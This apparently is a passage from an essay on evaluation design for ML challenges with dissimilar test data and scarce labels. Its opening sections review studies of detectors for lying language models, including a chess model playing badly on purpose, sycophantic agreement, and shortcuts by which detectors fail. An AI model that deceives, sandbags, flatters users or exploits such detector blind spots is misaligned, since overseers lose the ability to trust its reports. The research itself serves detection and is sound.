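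Al Zami and colleagues built three detectors, which provide a small test of whether rankings carry over. The first is an ordinary probe trained on statements that a model made under honest and deceptive instructions. The second uses the difference between a model's activations when it plays deceptive and honest characters. The third adds a direction found by comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can. The table gives average AUROCs.

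| Detector | Liars' Bench, Llama | Liars' Bench, Gemma | Hidden data, eight datasets | Place among 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.784 | 5 |
| Role-play direction | 0.899 | 0.900 | 0.705 | 11 |
| Role-play and knowledge directions | 0.906 | 0.847 | 0.657 | 16 |

The probe was the worst of the three detectors on Liars' Bench for both models, but the best on the hidden data. Al Zami and colleagues had designed the other two after seeing earlier methods fail on part of Liars' Bench, so those two may have been fitted to its particular lies.

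Part of the reversal may come from how the replies were processed. The main test, which was fixed in advance, left out the text in which a model reasons before answering. With that text included, the role-play direction scored 0.799 and would have come third.

The combined detector also scored 0.189 on a dataset called Echoblast. This reversal can't be due to chance, because the score is more than ten standard errors below 0.5. Some of EleutherAI's reversals could be, since it tested five probes on many distributions. A reversal also lowers the average more than guessing does. If the detector had guessed on Echoblast, its overall score would have been about 0.70 instead of 0.66.

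### Anthropic's controlled study

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) measured how well trained detectors work on unfamiliar types of lies. They prompted models from eight families to lie in 12 settings. In one, a chess program had a reason to play badly, and in another, models agreed with a user's mistaken opinion. They then trained Gemma models on half of the lie types to judge whether a reply was a lie, and tested them on the other half.

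On the familiar types, training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to about 0.95. On the unfamiliar types, the trained detectors scored between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than an untrained model that was simply asked about the lie. The unfamiliar lies might have been harder to detect, but this comparison shows that training helped very little with them.

Training the detectors on denials of the ability to draw pictures with text characters helped them detect deliberately bad chess, which also involves a pretended inability. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues found that superficial similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie did.

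The study compares training with prompting rather than ranking many independent entries, so it can't show how often dissimilar data would change a contest's winner, but it does show how misleading a test set of similar lies could be. The larger model Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no training, so the failure applies to this way of training detectors rather than to lie detection in general.

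### Checking facts instead of detecting lies

A detector that does well on unfamiliar lies may not be detecting lying, because the same shortcut may work on both familiar and unfamiliar lies. In most of the development data, the lies are false and the honest replies are true, so a detector can do well just by checking whether each reply is true.

EleutherAI's black-box entry relied largely on this method. The judge answered the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply, and separately rewrote the reply as a list of claims. It then classified the reply as honest or deceptive, with instructions to count even one confident false detail as deception. This works if the suspect and the judge believe the same things. Otherwise, an honest mistake looks like a lie, and the judge can miss a lie when the suspect says something true but believes it is false.

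Switching from questions about capitals to questions about chemistry, or from Qwen to Gemma, wouldn't expose a detector that uses falsehood as a shortcut for detecting lies, because falsehood and lying would still occur together. Similarly, testing at a new hospital may not expose a detector that uses chest tubes to identify collapsed lungs, because the two may occur together there too.

Even test data that do break the link may hardly affect the score. If a detector only flags replies or leaves them alone, catching a share h of the lies and wrongly flagging a share f of the honest replies, then

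AUROC = 1/2 + (h − f) / 2

Suppose every lie is false and a fact-checker flags every false statement. Then h is 1 and f is the share of honest replies that are mistakes. If 10% of honest replies are mistakes, the fact-checker still scores 0.95, even though it wrongly calls every honest mistake a lie. An organiser would have to score honest mistakes separately to see the problem.

Al Zami and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a part of Liars' Bench where models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest replies, so flagging every denial gives an AUROC of 0.916. One of their role-play directions did almost exactly this. At the benchmark's threshold, it flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials. When they compared only replies with the sentence "I do not know the answer",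 its AUROC fell to 0.712, within the range of random directions.

Identical wording removes that shortcut but can leave another. EleutherAI selected 60 trivia questions that a Gemma model answered correctly in all five trials and 60 that it got wrong every time. EleutherAI then paired every question with the same reply, a claim not to know the answer. Three judge models still separated the false claims from the true ones, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76, although the replies themselves contained no clue.

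The judges seem to have used their own knowledge as a guide to what Gemma knew. Whether a judge could answer the question was an even better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Within the set of questions a judge could answer, and within the set it couldn't, the judges did no better than chance. A judge's own knowledge is reasonable evidence about what a similar model believes, but it doesn't help when the suspect's knowledge is private. When EleutherAI tested denials about the suspect itself, with no outside fact to check, the judges performed at chance.

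### More varied data and uncertain labels

One natural response is to use more varied datasets. Honest mistakes can expose a detector that only checks facts, secrets can expose one that relies on shared knowledge, and identical wording can expose one that looks for denials. Role-play can also help. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes on 8,916 replies from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the true and false answers came from the same character. A detector that passed all of these tests could rely on far fewer shortcuts.

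Variety in the training data may also help, though the evidence is mixed:

- In Al Zami and colleagues' experiments on Llama, probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the others. Probes trained on five datasets and tested on the sixth averaged 0.850.
- *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a median AUROC of 0.94 for probes trained on 28 families of data, compared with 0.75 for an earlier method trained on lies about which country a city is in. The two methods also used different honest replies for comparison and read the activations differently.
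- Hopkins and colleagues found that combining datasets did not improve their detectors on unfamiliar types of lie.

Varied test data can't fix labels that are wrong about what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss several ways this can happen. A prompt that seems to make a model lie may have changed its belief instead. A model playing a deceptive character may only be following instructions. They also question whether a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is deceiving strategically or just responding to a cue. The challenge's definition does not depend on intent, but it still requires the organisers to know what the model believes.

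The labels in Hopkins and colleagues' study were unstable even with full information about each conversation. When they had GPT-5 check the original labels, about a quarter changed, including 46% of those for the type in which a model favours its own earlier statements.

Wrong labels can change which entry wins. Suppose 10% of the replies labelled as lies are honest and 10% of those labelled honest are lies. A perfect lie detector would score an AUROC of 0.90, while an entry that reproduced the labeller's mistakes would score 1. If the organisers used a language model to label every dataset, an entry based on a similar model could gain this advantage on both familiar and unfamiliar lies.

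*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tried to improve the labels by training 13 models to lie and using their written reasoning to check what they believed. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A judge that read the reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, which Cooney and colleagues attribute partly to having selected models whose beliefs were visible in the reasoning.

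A LessWrong post about the work, also called *Did you lie?*, explains why this bias is hard to avoid. To label a reply as a lie, the team making the dataset has to show that the model believes something else, which is itself a form of lie detection. The test therefore leaves out lies that no existing method can verify, however many independent teams contribute data.

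## What such designs can show when labels are scarce

Labels can be scarce as well as wrong, because they take work to produce. A radiologist has to check the outline of every lesion in a lung scan. To find out whether a language model solved a mathematics problem by luck, somebody has to write altered versions of the problem and run the model on each one. An organiser may have only a few dozen labelled test examples, and a mixed test set splits them into two smaller parts.

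### Splitting a small test set

Suppose an organiser has 100 labelled test examples, and an entry has a true accuracy of 80% on both similar and dissimilar data. Its score on all 100 examples has a standard error of 4.0 percentage points. If half of the examples are similar and half dissimilar, the score on each half has a standard error of 5.7 points. The drop from one half to the other combines both errors, so its standard error is 8.0 points. An entry that is equally accurate on both kinds of data could therefore seem to lose 10 points on dissimilar data by chance.

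A pooled score that weights the two halves equally is still as precise as the score on all 100 examples. It becomes less precise if the weights don't match the numbers of examples. With n_A similar examples, n_B dissimilar ones and a dissimilar share of w, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)) × √((1 − w)² / n_A + w² / n_B)

If only 10 of the 100 examples are dissimilar but w is one half, the standard error rises to 6.7 points, the same as with 36 examples split evenly. An organiser with few labels should therefore choose w first, then label the two kinds of data in that proportion.

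### How many examples a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. If each of two entries has its own sample of n examples, and their true accuracies are p₁ and p₂, this requires

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

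The 1.96 sets the 5% risk, and the 0.84 sets the 80% power. To tell 0.80 from 0.75, each entry needs about 1,090 examples, or 2,180 labels in total.

Testing both entries on the same examples takes far fewer labels. Let ψ be the share of examples that exactly one entry gets right, and δ the true difference in accuracy. A formula from 1987, which *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) uses to compare an old and a new version of a model, gives

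n = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

If the entries disagree in this sense on 15% of the examples, about 470 shared examples are enough to tell an accuracy of 0.80 from one of 0.75. The table shows other cases. If two entries with these accuracies made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on 35% of examples.

| True difference | Entries disagree on 10% | On 15% | On 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
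| 2 points | 1,960 | 2,940 | 6,870 |
| 5 points | 310 | 470 | 1,100 |
| 10 points | 80 | 120 | 270 |

These numbers apply to one pair of entries chosen in advance. An organiser who compares the leader with nine rivals, and corrects for the nine comparisons, needs about 780 shared examples instead of 470.

Many published comparisons fall well short of this. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) examines methods for choosing which video frames to give a model before it answers questions. With 200 questions, the smallest difference a paired test could reliably detect was between 8.3 and 10.4 points, while the reported gains for such methods were between 1 and 5 points.

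With a few dozen examples, some comparisons can't produce a significant result. If two entries disagree on five examples and the same entry is right every time, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided 6% of the time, whichever entry came out ahead. Significance at the usual 5% level therefore requires at least six disagreements. Two entries that disagree on 15% of examples will typically disagree on only three or four in a set of 23. *SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents respect the limits of their permissions, has 45 scenarios and includes a table that marks the cases where no result could be significant. The software for *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for checking language models for unfair treatment, labels any group of fewer than 25 pairs "insufficient sample" and reports only a margin of error for it.

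A small test can detect a large failure. In the earlier scoring example, the brittle entry scored 5 points higher than the robust one on similar data and 25 points lower on dissimilar data. If the two entries make their mistakes independently, it takes about 440 similar examples to show the first difference but only about 57 dissimilar examples to show the second. If an organiser suspects that some of the leading entries rely on a shortcut, scarce labels are probably more useful in the dissimilar part.

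### Counting sources as well as examples

If those 57 examples all come from one source, they count as a single observation about unfamiliar sources in general, as hospital C did in the sepsis challenge.

Suppose an entry's true accuracy varies from source to source with standard deviation τ, and the organiser picks D sources at random and labels m examples from each. The standard error of the entry's average accuracy over all such sources is then roughly

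SE = √(τ² / D + s² / (D × m))

where s² is the variance of a single result within a source, or about 0.16 for an accuracy of 80%. More examples per source shrink only the second term. With τ at 8 points, the same 100 labels give very different precision:

| Sources | Examples from each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 8.9 points |
| 2 | 50 | 6.9 points |
| 5 | 20 | 5.4 points |
| 10 | 10 | 4.7 points |
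| 50 | 2 | 4.2 points |

Even with unlimited examples from a single source, the standard error would stay at 8 points. A ranking's reliability depends on how much one entry's lead over another varies between sources. That variation is smaller if the same sources are hard for all entries, but among the *NICO++* photographs it was large enough to reverse the order of the two best methods.

A challenge can have few independent units even if its data come from one event. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples. The 46 teams made 731 submissions, and the hidden data consisted of 14 tasks from five problems, each about a different language. An entry that happened to suit one language could gain on several tasks. The final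 leaderboard also included the eight tasks on which teams had received scores during the contest.

### The COVID-19 lung scan challenge

In late 2020, a challenge on COVID-19 combined a small test set with a single unfamiliar source. Entrants had to outline the damaged areas in three-dimensional lung scans. *Rapid Artificial Intelligence Solutions in a Pandemic* (Roth, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports that 1,096 teams registered, 225 submitted results on the feedback data and 98 completed the final test.

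The organisers had 295 labelled scans. A Chinese collection supplied 199 for training, 50 for feedback and 23 for the final test. The other 23 test scans came from an American collection that entrants had not received. Teams could submit once a day during the feedback phase but saw no scores on the final test.

The main measure was the Dice coefficient, an overlap score. If E is the volume that an entry marks and R is the volume in the radiologist's outline, then

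overlap = 2 × (volume in both E and R) / (E + R)

A perfect outline scores 1, and one that misses the damage completely scores 0. Two other measures compared the surfaces of the outlines and the total volume of damage. The organisers ranked entries on all three measures for each of the two sources and weighted the six rankings equally, so the dissimilar source counted for half.

The table shows seven of the ten finalists. A low average rank is good.

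| Team | Place | Average rank | Overlap, familiar source | Overlap, unfamiliar source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 1 | 2.6 | 0.734 | 0.598 |
| German Cancer Research Center | 2 | 6.0 | 0.740 | 0.569 |
| Lynbrook High School | 3 | 7.7 | 0.729 | 0.559 |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | 4 | 8.4 | 0.728 | 0.588 |
| Shenzhen University | 8 | 9.4 | 0.723 | 0.593 |
| Fraunhofer MEVIS | 9 | 10.6 | 0.722 | 0.545 |
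| Polytechnic Institute of Cávado and Ave | 10 | 11.3 | 0.717 | 0.581 |

All ten finalists had lower overlap on the American scans, by 0.13 to 0.18. These results are weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be, because all ten finalists were tested on the same scans and used variants of the same network design. The winner's average overlap fell by 0.136, just over two standard errors (one standard error was about 0.067). Its median fell less, from 0.782 to 0.700, so a few very bad outlines account for part of the drop in the average. In one American scan, the top two entries both marked a normal blood vessel as damaged and missed the real damage.

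Roth and colleagues think differences in image resolution, scanners and scanning procedures were probably the main causes. The labels may also have contributed. An existing program drew each outline, and a single radiologist corrected it. If the program made worse outlines on American scans and the radiologist didn't fix all the errors, good entries would have lost points there.

The test can't reliably rank the finalists on either source. Their scores lay within 0.024 of each other on the familiar scans. On the unfamiliar scans they lay within 0.053, which is about the standard error of a single score. Comparing the entries scan by scan would help, but not enough. The two best entries on the American scans had average scores 0.005 apart. If the difference between their scores varied from scan to scan with a standard deviation of 0.1, it would take about 3,100 scans to detect a true difference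 of 0.005.

Among the ten finalists, the rank correlation between overlap on the American scans and overlap on the Chinese scans was about 0.14. With ten entries, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant. Including only finalists probably lowered the correlation, because an entry that did badly on one source could reach the top ten only by doing well on the other. These results therefore don't show that entries rank differently on the two sources.

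#### What the bootstrap could and couldn't measure

Because there were so few test scans, the organisers used a bootstrap like the Multi-Bootstrap described earlier, but resampled only the test scans. For each of the six rankings, they drew 23 scans with replacement from the original 23, ranked the entries again using statistical tests between every pair, and repeated the process 1,000 times.

The winner's average rank of 2.6 was clearly better than the second team's 6.0, and the entries in places three to eight averaged between 7.7 and 9.4. Because the winner did well on several measures, its lead is better supported than it would be by overlap scores alone. However, the six rankings aren't independent tests, because three measures of the same outline tend to rise and fall together.

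The bootstrap also can't measure the effect of using only one new source. Resampling 23 American scans imitates a test on more patients from the same collection, not on patients from a hospital in Brazil. This limitation applies even when the result is perfectly stable. In the *CrossMoDA 2021 challenge*, on outlining a tumour near the inner ear, the winner came first in all 1,000 bootstrap samples. That rules out a lucky choice of scans from those sources, but it doesn't show how the winner would rank on scans from other sources.

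The unfamiliar source may also have been partly familiar to the winner. Both collections came from the same public archive. The winning team noticed this and trained on unlabelled scans from the archive, using labels generated by its own network. The fifth-placed team tried the same idea but left out its extra scans after finding that they overlapped with the final test data. Roth and colleagues don't say whether the winner's extra scans also overlapped. If they did, the winner's smaller drop on the American scans might be partly due to having trained on some of them.

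### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contest with even fewer labels and a more unusual prediction problem. It builds on the AI Mathematical Olympiad, in which AI systems solve competition problems. A model may give the right answer because it reasons well, or because the problem resembles one it has seen. Entrants receive a problem and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model will still succeed after the problem has been altered. They can examine the model's internal activations. The label is "robust" if the model still succeeds and "spurious" if it doesn't.

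The proposal has 150 training problems and 30 private test problems, all of olympiad type. The organisers promise that at least half of the problems in each set will be new, and they plan to report scores separately for published and unpublished problems. This would help to expose entries that depend on a model having memorised a problem. Otherwise, the design mostly tests similar data, because the public validation data cover every type of model in the private test and the proposal doesn't reserve part of the score for a different kind of problem or model.

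Štefánik and colleagues argue that 30 problems are enough because the organisers can combine them with at least eight models to make about 240 test cases. That would be right if the cases were independent. But in the labelled data from the actual contest, the labels matched in all 20 pairs where two of the four smaller models had a label for the same problem. If this pattern holds and an entry also gives one verdict per problem, 240 cases contain no more information than 30. For an entry with 70% accuracy, the standard error is then 8.4 points instead of 3.0.

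According to Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, submissions closed on 25 October 2026 and the workshop takes place on 11 December. No final results had appeared by early December, so teams' feedback scores can't yet be compared with their private ones.

### One team's experience with 71 labels

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how hard it was for one of the teams to choose a method. The team had 71 labelled rows from the organisers, each a combination of a model and a problem. The rows covered only 36 problems, some of which were the same problem with one number changed. The leaderboards used hidden validation sets of 14 cases for small models and 21 for the main track.

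The team first compared twelve candidate methods on its own labelled data. The best was a statistic based on the probabilities a model assigns to the least expected words in a problem. It had an AUROC of 0.867, and the result remained significant after correction for the number of candidates (p = 0.001). But it got four of the 14 hidden cases right. A simpler measure of how familiar the text was to the model got 10 right, although it had failed the team's own check.

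Neither hidden score is strong evidence by itself. Random guessing would get at least 10 of 14 right 9% of the time, and 4 or fewer right equally often. If 20 teams guessed, there would be an 85% chance that at least one reached 10. The team also reversed a ranking that had scored 4, and the reversed version scored 10. This result adds no confirmation, because flipping all 14 answers always turns 4 right into 10.

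The team's final method predicts that easier problems are robust. It judges difficulty by estimating, from a model's activations, how long a reference model would need to reason about the problem. On the small-model track, it got 10 of 14 right, while a constant answer for each model got 9. On the main track, it got 14 of 21, against 12 for constant answers. Its lead was much larger on the 34 labelled small-model rows, with 28 right against 18, but the team had used those rows to decide that easier problems should count as robust.

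When Ishraq and colleagues tested the idea on a second population, 137 labelled rows from MATH, a collection of mostly easier mathematics problems, the signal reversed. Its AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.35 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.45), which is unlikely to be due to chance. The labels in the two populations seem to reflect different weaknesses. On MATH, most spurious labels came from moving a problem into a different setting, and the easy problems had undergone that change more often. On the olympiad problems, the most common cause was an added statement that contradicted the rest of the problem, so the right response was to say it had no solution. The olympiad estimate rests on only seven problems.

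The second population was useful for showing the team that its rule didn't hold everywhere. But that population would have been a bad basis for choosing an entry for the olympiad test, because "robust" meant something different there. This is a form of concept shift, which is harder to notice when labels are scarce. Many of the team's negative results are also weak. Detecting the effects it observed with 80% power would have required 63 to 320 labelled rows, but the team had only 33 to 61, which gave 14% to 53% power.

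A tiny leaderboard also leaks its labels quickly. The team submitted "spurious" for every case and scored 7 of 14. It then changed the answer to "robust" for one model's cases at a time and watched whether the score rose or fell. This revealed how many of each model's cases were robust, which the team used to set its thresholds. The 17 scores it recorded under the early rules left only two possible patterns for the 14 hidden labels. The private test will use new problems, so this knowledge may help little there and could hurt if the balance of labels differs.

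### More domains with fewer examples each

If the labels are few, an organiser can at least spread them over more sources. MIDOG 2022 did this with 100 cases from ten domains. The best allocation depends on costs. Suppose adding a source costs C, for contracts and data transfer, and each label costs c. For a fixed budget, the standard error of the average is smallest with

m = (s / τ) × √(C / c)

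examples from each source. With s at 0.4, τ at 0.08 and a source that costs as much as 25 labels, that is 25 examples per source. If new sources cost no more than a single label, it is 5.

Some evidence suggests that success across many tasks carries over to new ones. *The Medical Segmentation Decathlon* scored methods on several tasks of outlining organs and tumours in scans. Over the next two years its winner, nnU-Net, won 33 of the 53 later tasks in which it competed, sometimes with small modifications. Most of the finalists in the COVID-19 challenge also built on it. These later contests weren't a random sample, and the people who adapted nnU-Net may have contributed to its success, but a lucky entry would be very unlikely to win so often.

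Spreading labels across sources works badly if the sources differ only in name, like the simulated streets built from the same seven blocks. Spreading them also makes the score for each source almost useless, so the organiser can no longer use a worst-domain rule or find out which scanner causes problems. With only two labelled examples from a source, the organiser can't tell whether its labels follow a different convention.

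### Labelling only the disagreements

An organiser comparing the accuracy of two finalists only needs to label the examples on which they disagree. If the finalists answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 150, labelling those 150 gives exactly the same difference in accuracy as labelling all 1,000.

Labelling only the examples on which two entries disagree shows the organiser which entry is better but not how good either is. If both entries use the same shortcut, they will agree on the examples where it fails, and nobody will label those examples. In human_age, two entries that read the printed word perfectly would never disagree. Labelling a random sample of the agreements as well would reveal this problem. With more than two finalists, the organiser has to label every example on which any of them differ, and a new entry may disagree with the old ones on examples that have no label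 yet.

Cases where entries disagree also tend to be hard, so human labels may be less reliable there. If a labeller gets a share e of these yes-or-no cases wrong, regardless of which entry is right, one entry's measured lead over the other shrinks to 1 − 2e times its true size. With e at 20%, a 5-point lead looks like 3 points, and the organiser needs about 2.8 times as many examples to detect it. The method also doesn't work directly for AUROC, which isn't a count of right answers.

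### Generated variants

A program can sometimes turn one labelled example into many. For the AIMO challenge, mathematicians wrote symbolic templates for olympiad problems. In one, the side lengths of a triangle become variables, with conditions that keep the problem valid. A short program calculates the right answer for any permitted values, so the organisers can test whether a model still solves the problem when the numbers change.

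Variants are very useful for deciding whether a model's success on one problem is robust, because that is a question about the problem's variants. They are much less useful as a substitute for more problems. Suppose an organiser makes m variants of each of k problems, and an entry's results on variants of the same problem have correlation ρ. The effective number of independent examples is

n_eff = k × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

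With 30 problems, 10 variants of each and a correlation of 0.5 between variants of the same problem, the 300 examples give about as much information as 55 independent ones. More variants can't raise this above k/ρ, the number of problems divided by the correlation, which is 60 here. *Qistas* makes the same kind of correction for pairs of prompts that share a template. The altered copies of heart recordings in the Chagas challenge are a more extreme case.

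Generated variants can also have wrong labels or reveal how the program made them, like the artificial "alien" signals in the telescope contest. Ishraq and colleagues tried to produce more robustness labels with the organisers' procedure. On olympiad problems, their labels agreed only weakly with the official ones. The agreement score was 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the margin of error included 0. On MATH, the agreement was slightly worse than chance.

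### Estimates from unlabelled data

Unlabelled examples are often plentiful, and there are ways to estimate accuracy from them. One uses only the agreement between entries. Suppose three entries answer yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently, each equally often on both kinds of question. Let q be twice an entry's accuracy minus 1, and c twice the share of examples on which two entries agree, minus 1. Then c₁₂ = q₁q₂ for entries 1 and 2, and similarly for the other pairs, so

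q₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

If the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of examples, the organiser can work out without any labels that q₁ is 0.8 and the first entry's accuracy is 90%, assuming that entry does better than guessing.

The assumption of independent mistakes is rarely true, and it is especially inaccurate in the cases where a mixed test set is most needed. Three entries that read the word in human_age would always agree, so the formula would give each an accuracy of 100% instead of 50%. Disagreement could still be a useful warning sign, since entries that suddenly start to disagree at a new hospital can't all be right.

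A safer approach, called prediction-powered inference, combines many unlabelled examples with a few labelled ones. A judge, such as a language model, guesses the labels of N unlabelled examples, and the organiser uses these guesses to score the entry. The organiser then measures on n labelled examples how far the judge's verdicts about the entry differ from the truth, and corrects the score:

estimated accuracy = average verdict on N examples + average of (truth − verdict) on n examples

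A biased judge does not bias the result, because the correction removes the bias on average. How much the method helps depends on how often the judge is wrong. The table assumes 50 labels, 5,000 unlabelled examples, an entry with 80% accuracy, and judge errors that are equally common in both directions.

| Share of wrong verdicts | Standard error | Labels that would give the same precision |
|---|---|---|
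| 2% | 2.1 points | 370 |
| 10% | 4.5 points | 79 |
| 20% | 6.3 points | 40 |

With a judge that is wrong 20% of the time, the organiser would do better to ignore it and use the 50 labels alone. Versions of the method that give a poor judge less weight avoid this loss. An excellent judge can also cause a problem when labels are few. If it is wrong 2% of the time, there is a 36% chance that the 50 labelled examples contain none of its mistakes, in which case the correction would be zero and the usual margin of error would be too small.

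The labelled examples also have to be a random sample of the population being estimated. Labels from a familiar hospital can't correct for a judge's mistakes at an unfamiliar one, where the judge may make more mistakes. An organiser with a mixed test set therefore needs some labels from every new source, or has to assume that the judge is equally reliable everywhere.

### Announcing a group of winners

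If the test can't separate the leading entries, the organiser can say so and name them all. This avoids rewarding one team for luck, but the announcement shouldn't call the entries equally good. As *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) points out, finding no significant difference between two models doesn't show that they perform equally well. The paper compares two networks for recognising diseases in images of the digestive tract. To test whether they were equally good, the researchers chose a margin of 3 percentage points in advance and checked whether the true difference lay inside it.

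Showing that two entries are about equally accurate takes more labels than a small contest will have. If two entries are equally accurate and disagree on 15% of examples, it takes about 1,430 shared examples to show with 80% power that their accuracies are within 3 percentage points. A joint win in a small contest therefore means only that the test did not detect a difference between the entries.

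The boundaries of the group can also be hard to draw. Entry A may not differ significantly from B, nor B from C, although A is clearly better than C. The organiser can avoid arguments by fixing a rule in advance, such as including every entry not significantly worse than the leader. With 23 scans, that group could include much of the field, which wouldn't be much help to a hospital that has to choose one program. One team could also fill the group with near-copies of the same entry.

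The group can be more useful as a shortlist. An organiser who keeps some unlabelled data in reserve can wait until the finalists are known, then label the cases on which the finalists disagree, since those labels can still change the result.

### Labels for training or for testing

Every label that an organiser gives to entrants is a label that can't go into the hidden test. More training data should make all the entries better, while more test data make it more likely that the best one wins. The two benefits can be compared under simple assumptions. If the true accuracies of M entries follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and noise in the test scores has standard error SE, the winner's expected advantage over the average entry is

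advantage = z_M × σ² / √(σ² + SE²)

where z_M is the same factor as in the earlier formula for the best of many equal entries, and is 1.87 for 20 entries. With σ at 3 points and an average accuracy of 80%, the advantage grows as follows:

| Test examples | Winner's expected advantage over the average entry |
|---|---|
| 50 | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 3.4 points |
| 200 | 4.1 points |
| 1,000 | 5.2 points |

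Moving 100 labels from training to testing, which doubles the test to 200 examples, therefore gains about 0.7 points through better selection. The move is worthwhile if losing those training labels would make each entry 0.3 points worse, but not if it would make each entry 3 points worse. The labels are more likely to be worth keeping for training when entrants have very few. This calculation only concerns the quality of the winning entry, and an organiser who mainly wants to know whether any entry is good enough to use should put more labels in the test.

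If the organiser gives entrants half of the American scans with their labels, the other half no longer tests how entries cope with an unfamiliar source. With several new sources, the organiser can give some to entrants and keep the others entirely for testing. With only one, the organiser must choose between helping entrants handle that source and testing how their entries perform on it without having seen it.

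The COVID-19 organisers used 249 of their 295 labelled scans for training and feedback. If the archive had enough suitable American scans, they could have labelled 50 more of those instead of the 50 used for feedback. This would have cut the standard error of the winner's overlap on the unfamiliar source from about 0.055 to 0.031. Entrants would have had no leaderboard, but they could have held back some of their training scans to check their progress.

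An organiser who can retrain the entries can use the same labels for both training and testing. In leave-one-source-out testing, the organiser trains each entry on all sources but one, tests it on the remaining source, and repeats this until every source has been used for testing once. Entrants have to submit training code and must not have seen the labels they will be tested on. The results apply to the training method rather than to one finished model, and the scores for different sources aren't independent, because their training data overlap. The COVID-19 challenge had only two sources, so this approach would have produced two results, one from networks trained on only 23 scans.

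Methods that learn without the scarce labels ease the trade-off. Ishraq and colleagues trained their probes on 497 olympiad problems that had no robustness labels, using the length of a model's reasoning as the target. They still needed labels to decide whether easy problems were the robust ones, and the answer reversed on MATH. A method that uses almost no labelled training data therefore still needs labelled test data from more than one population.
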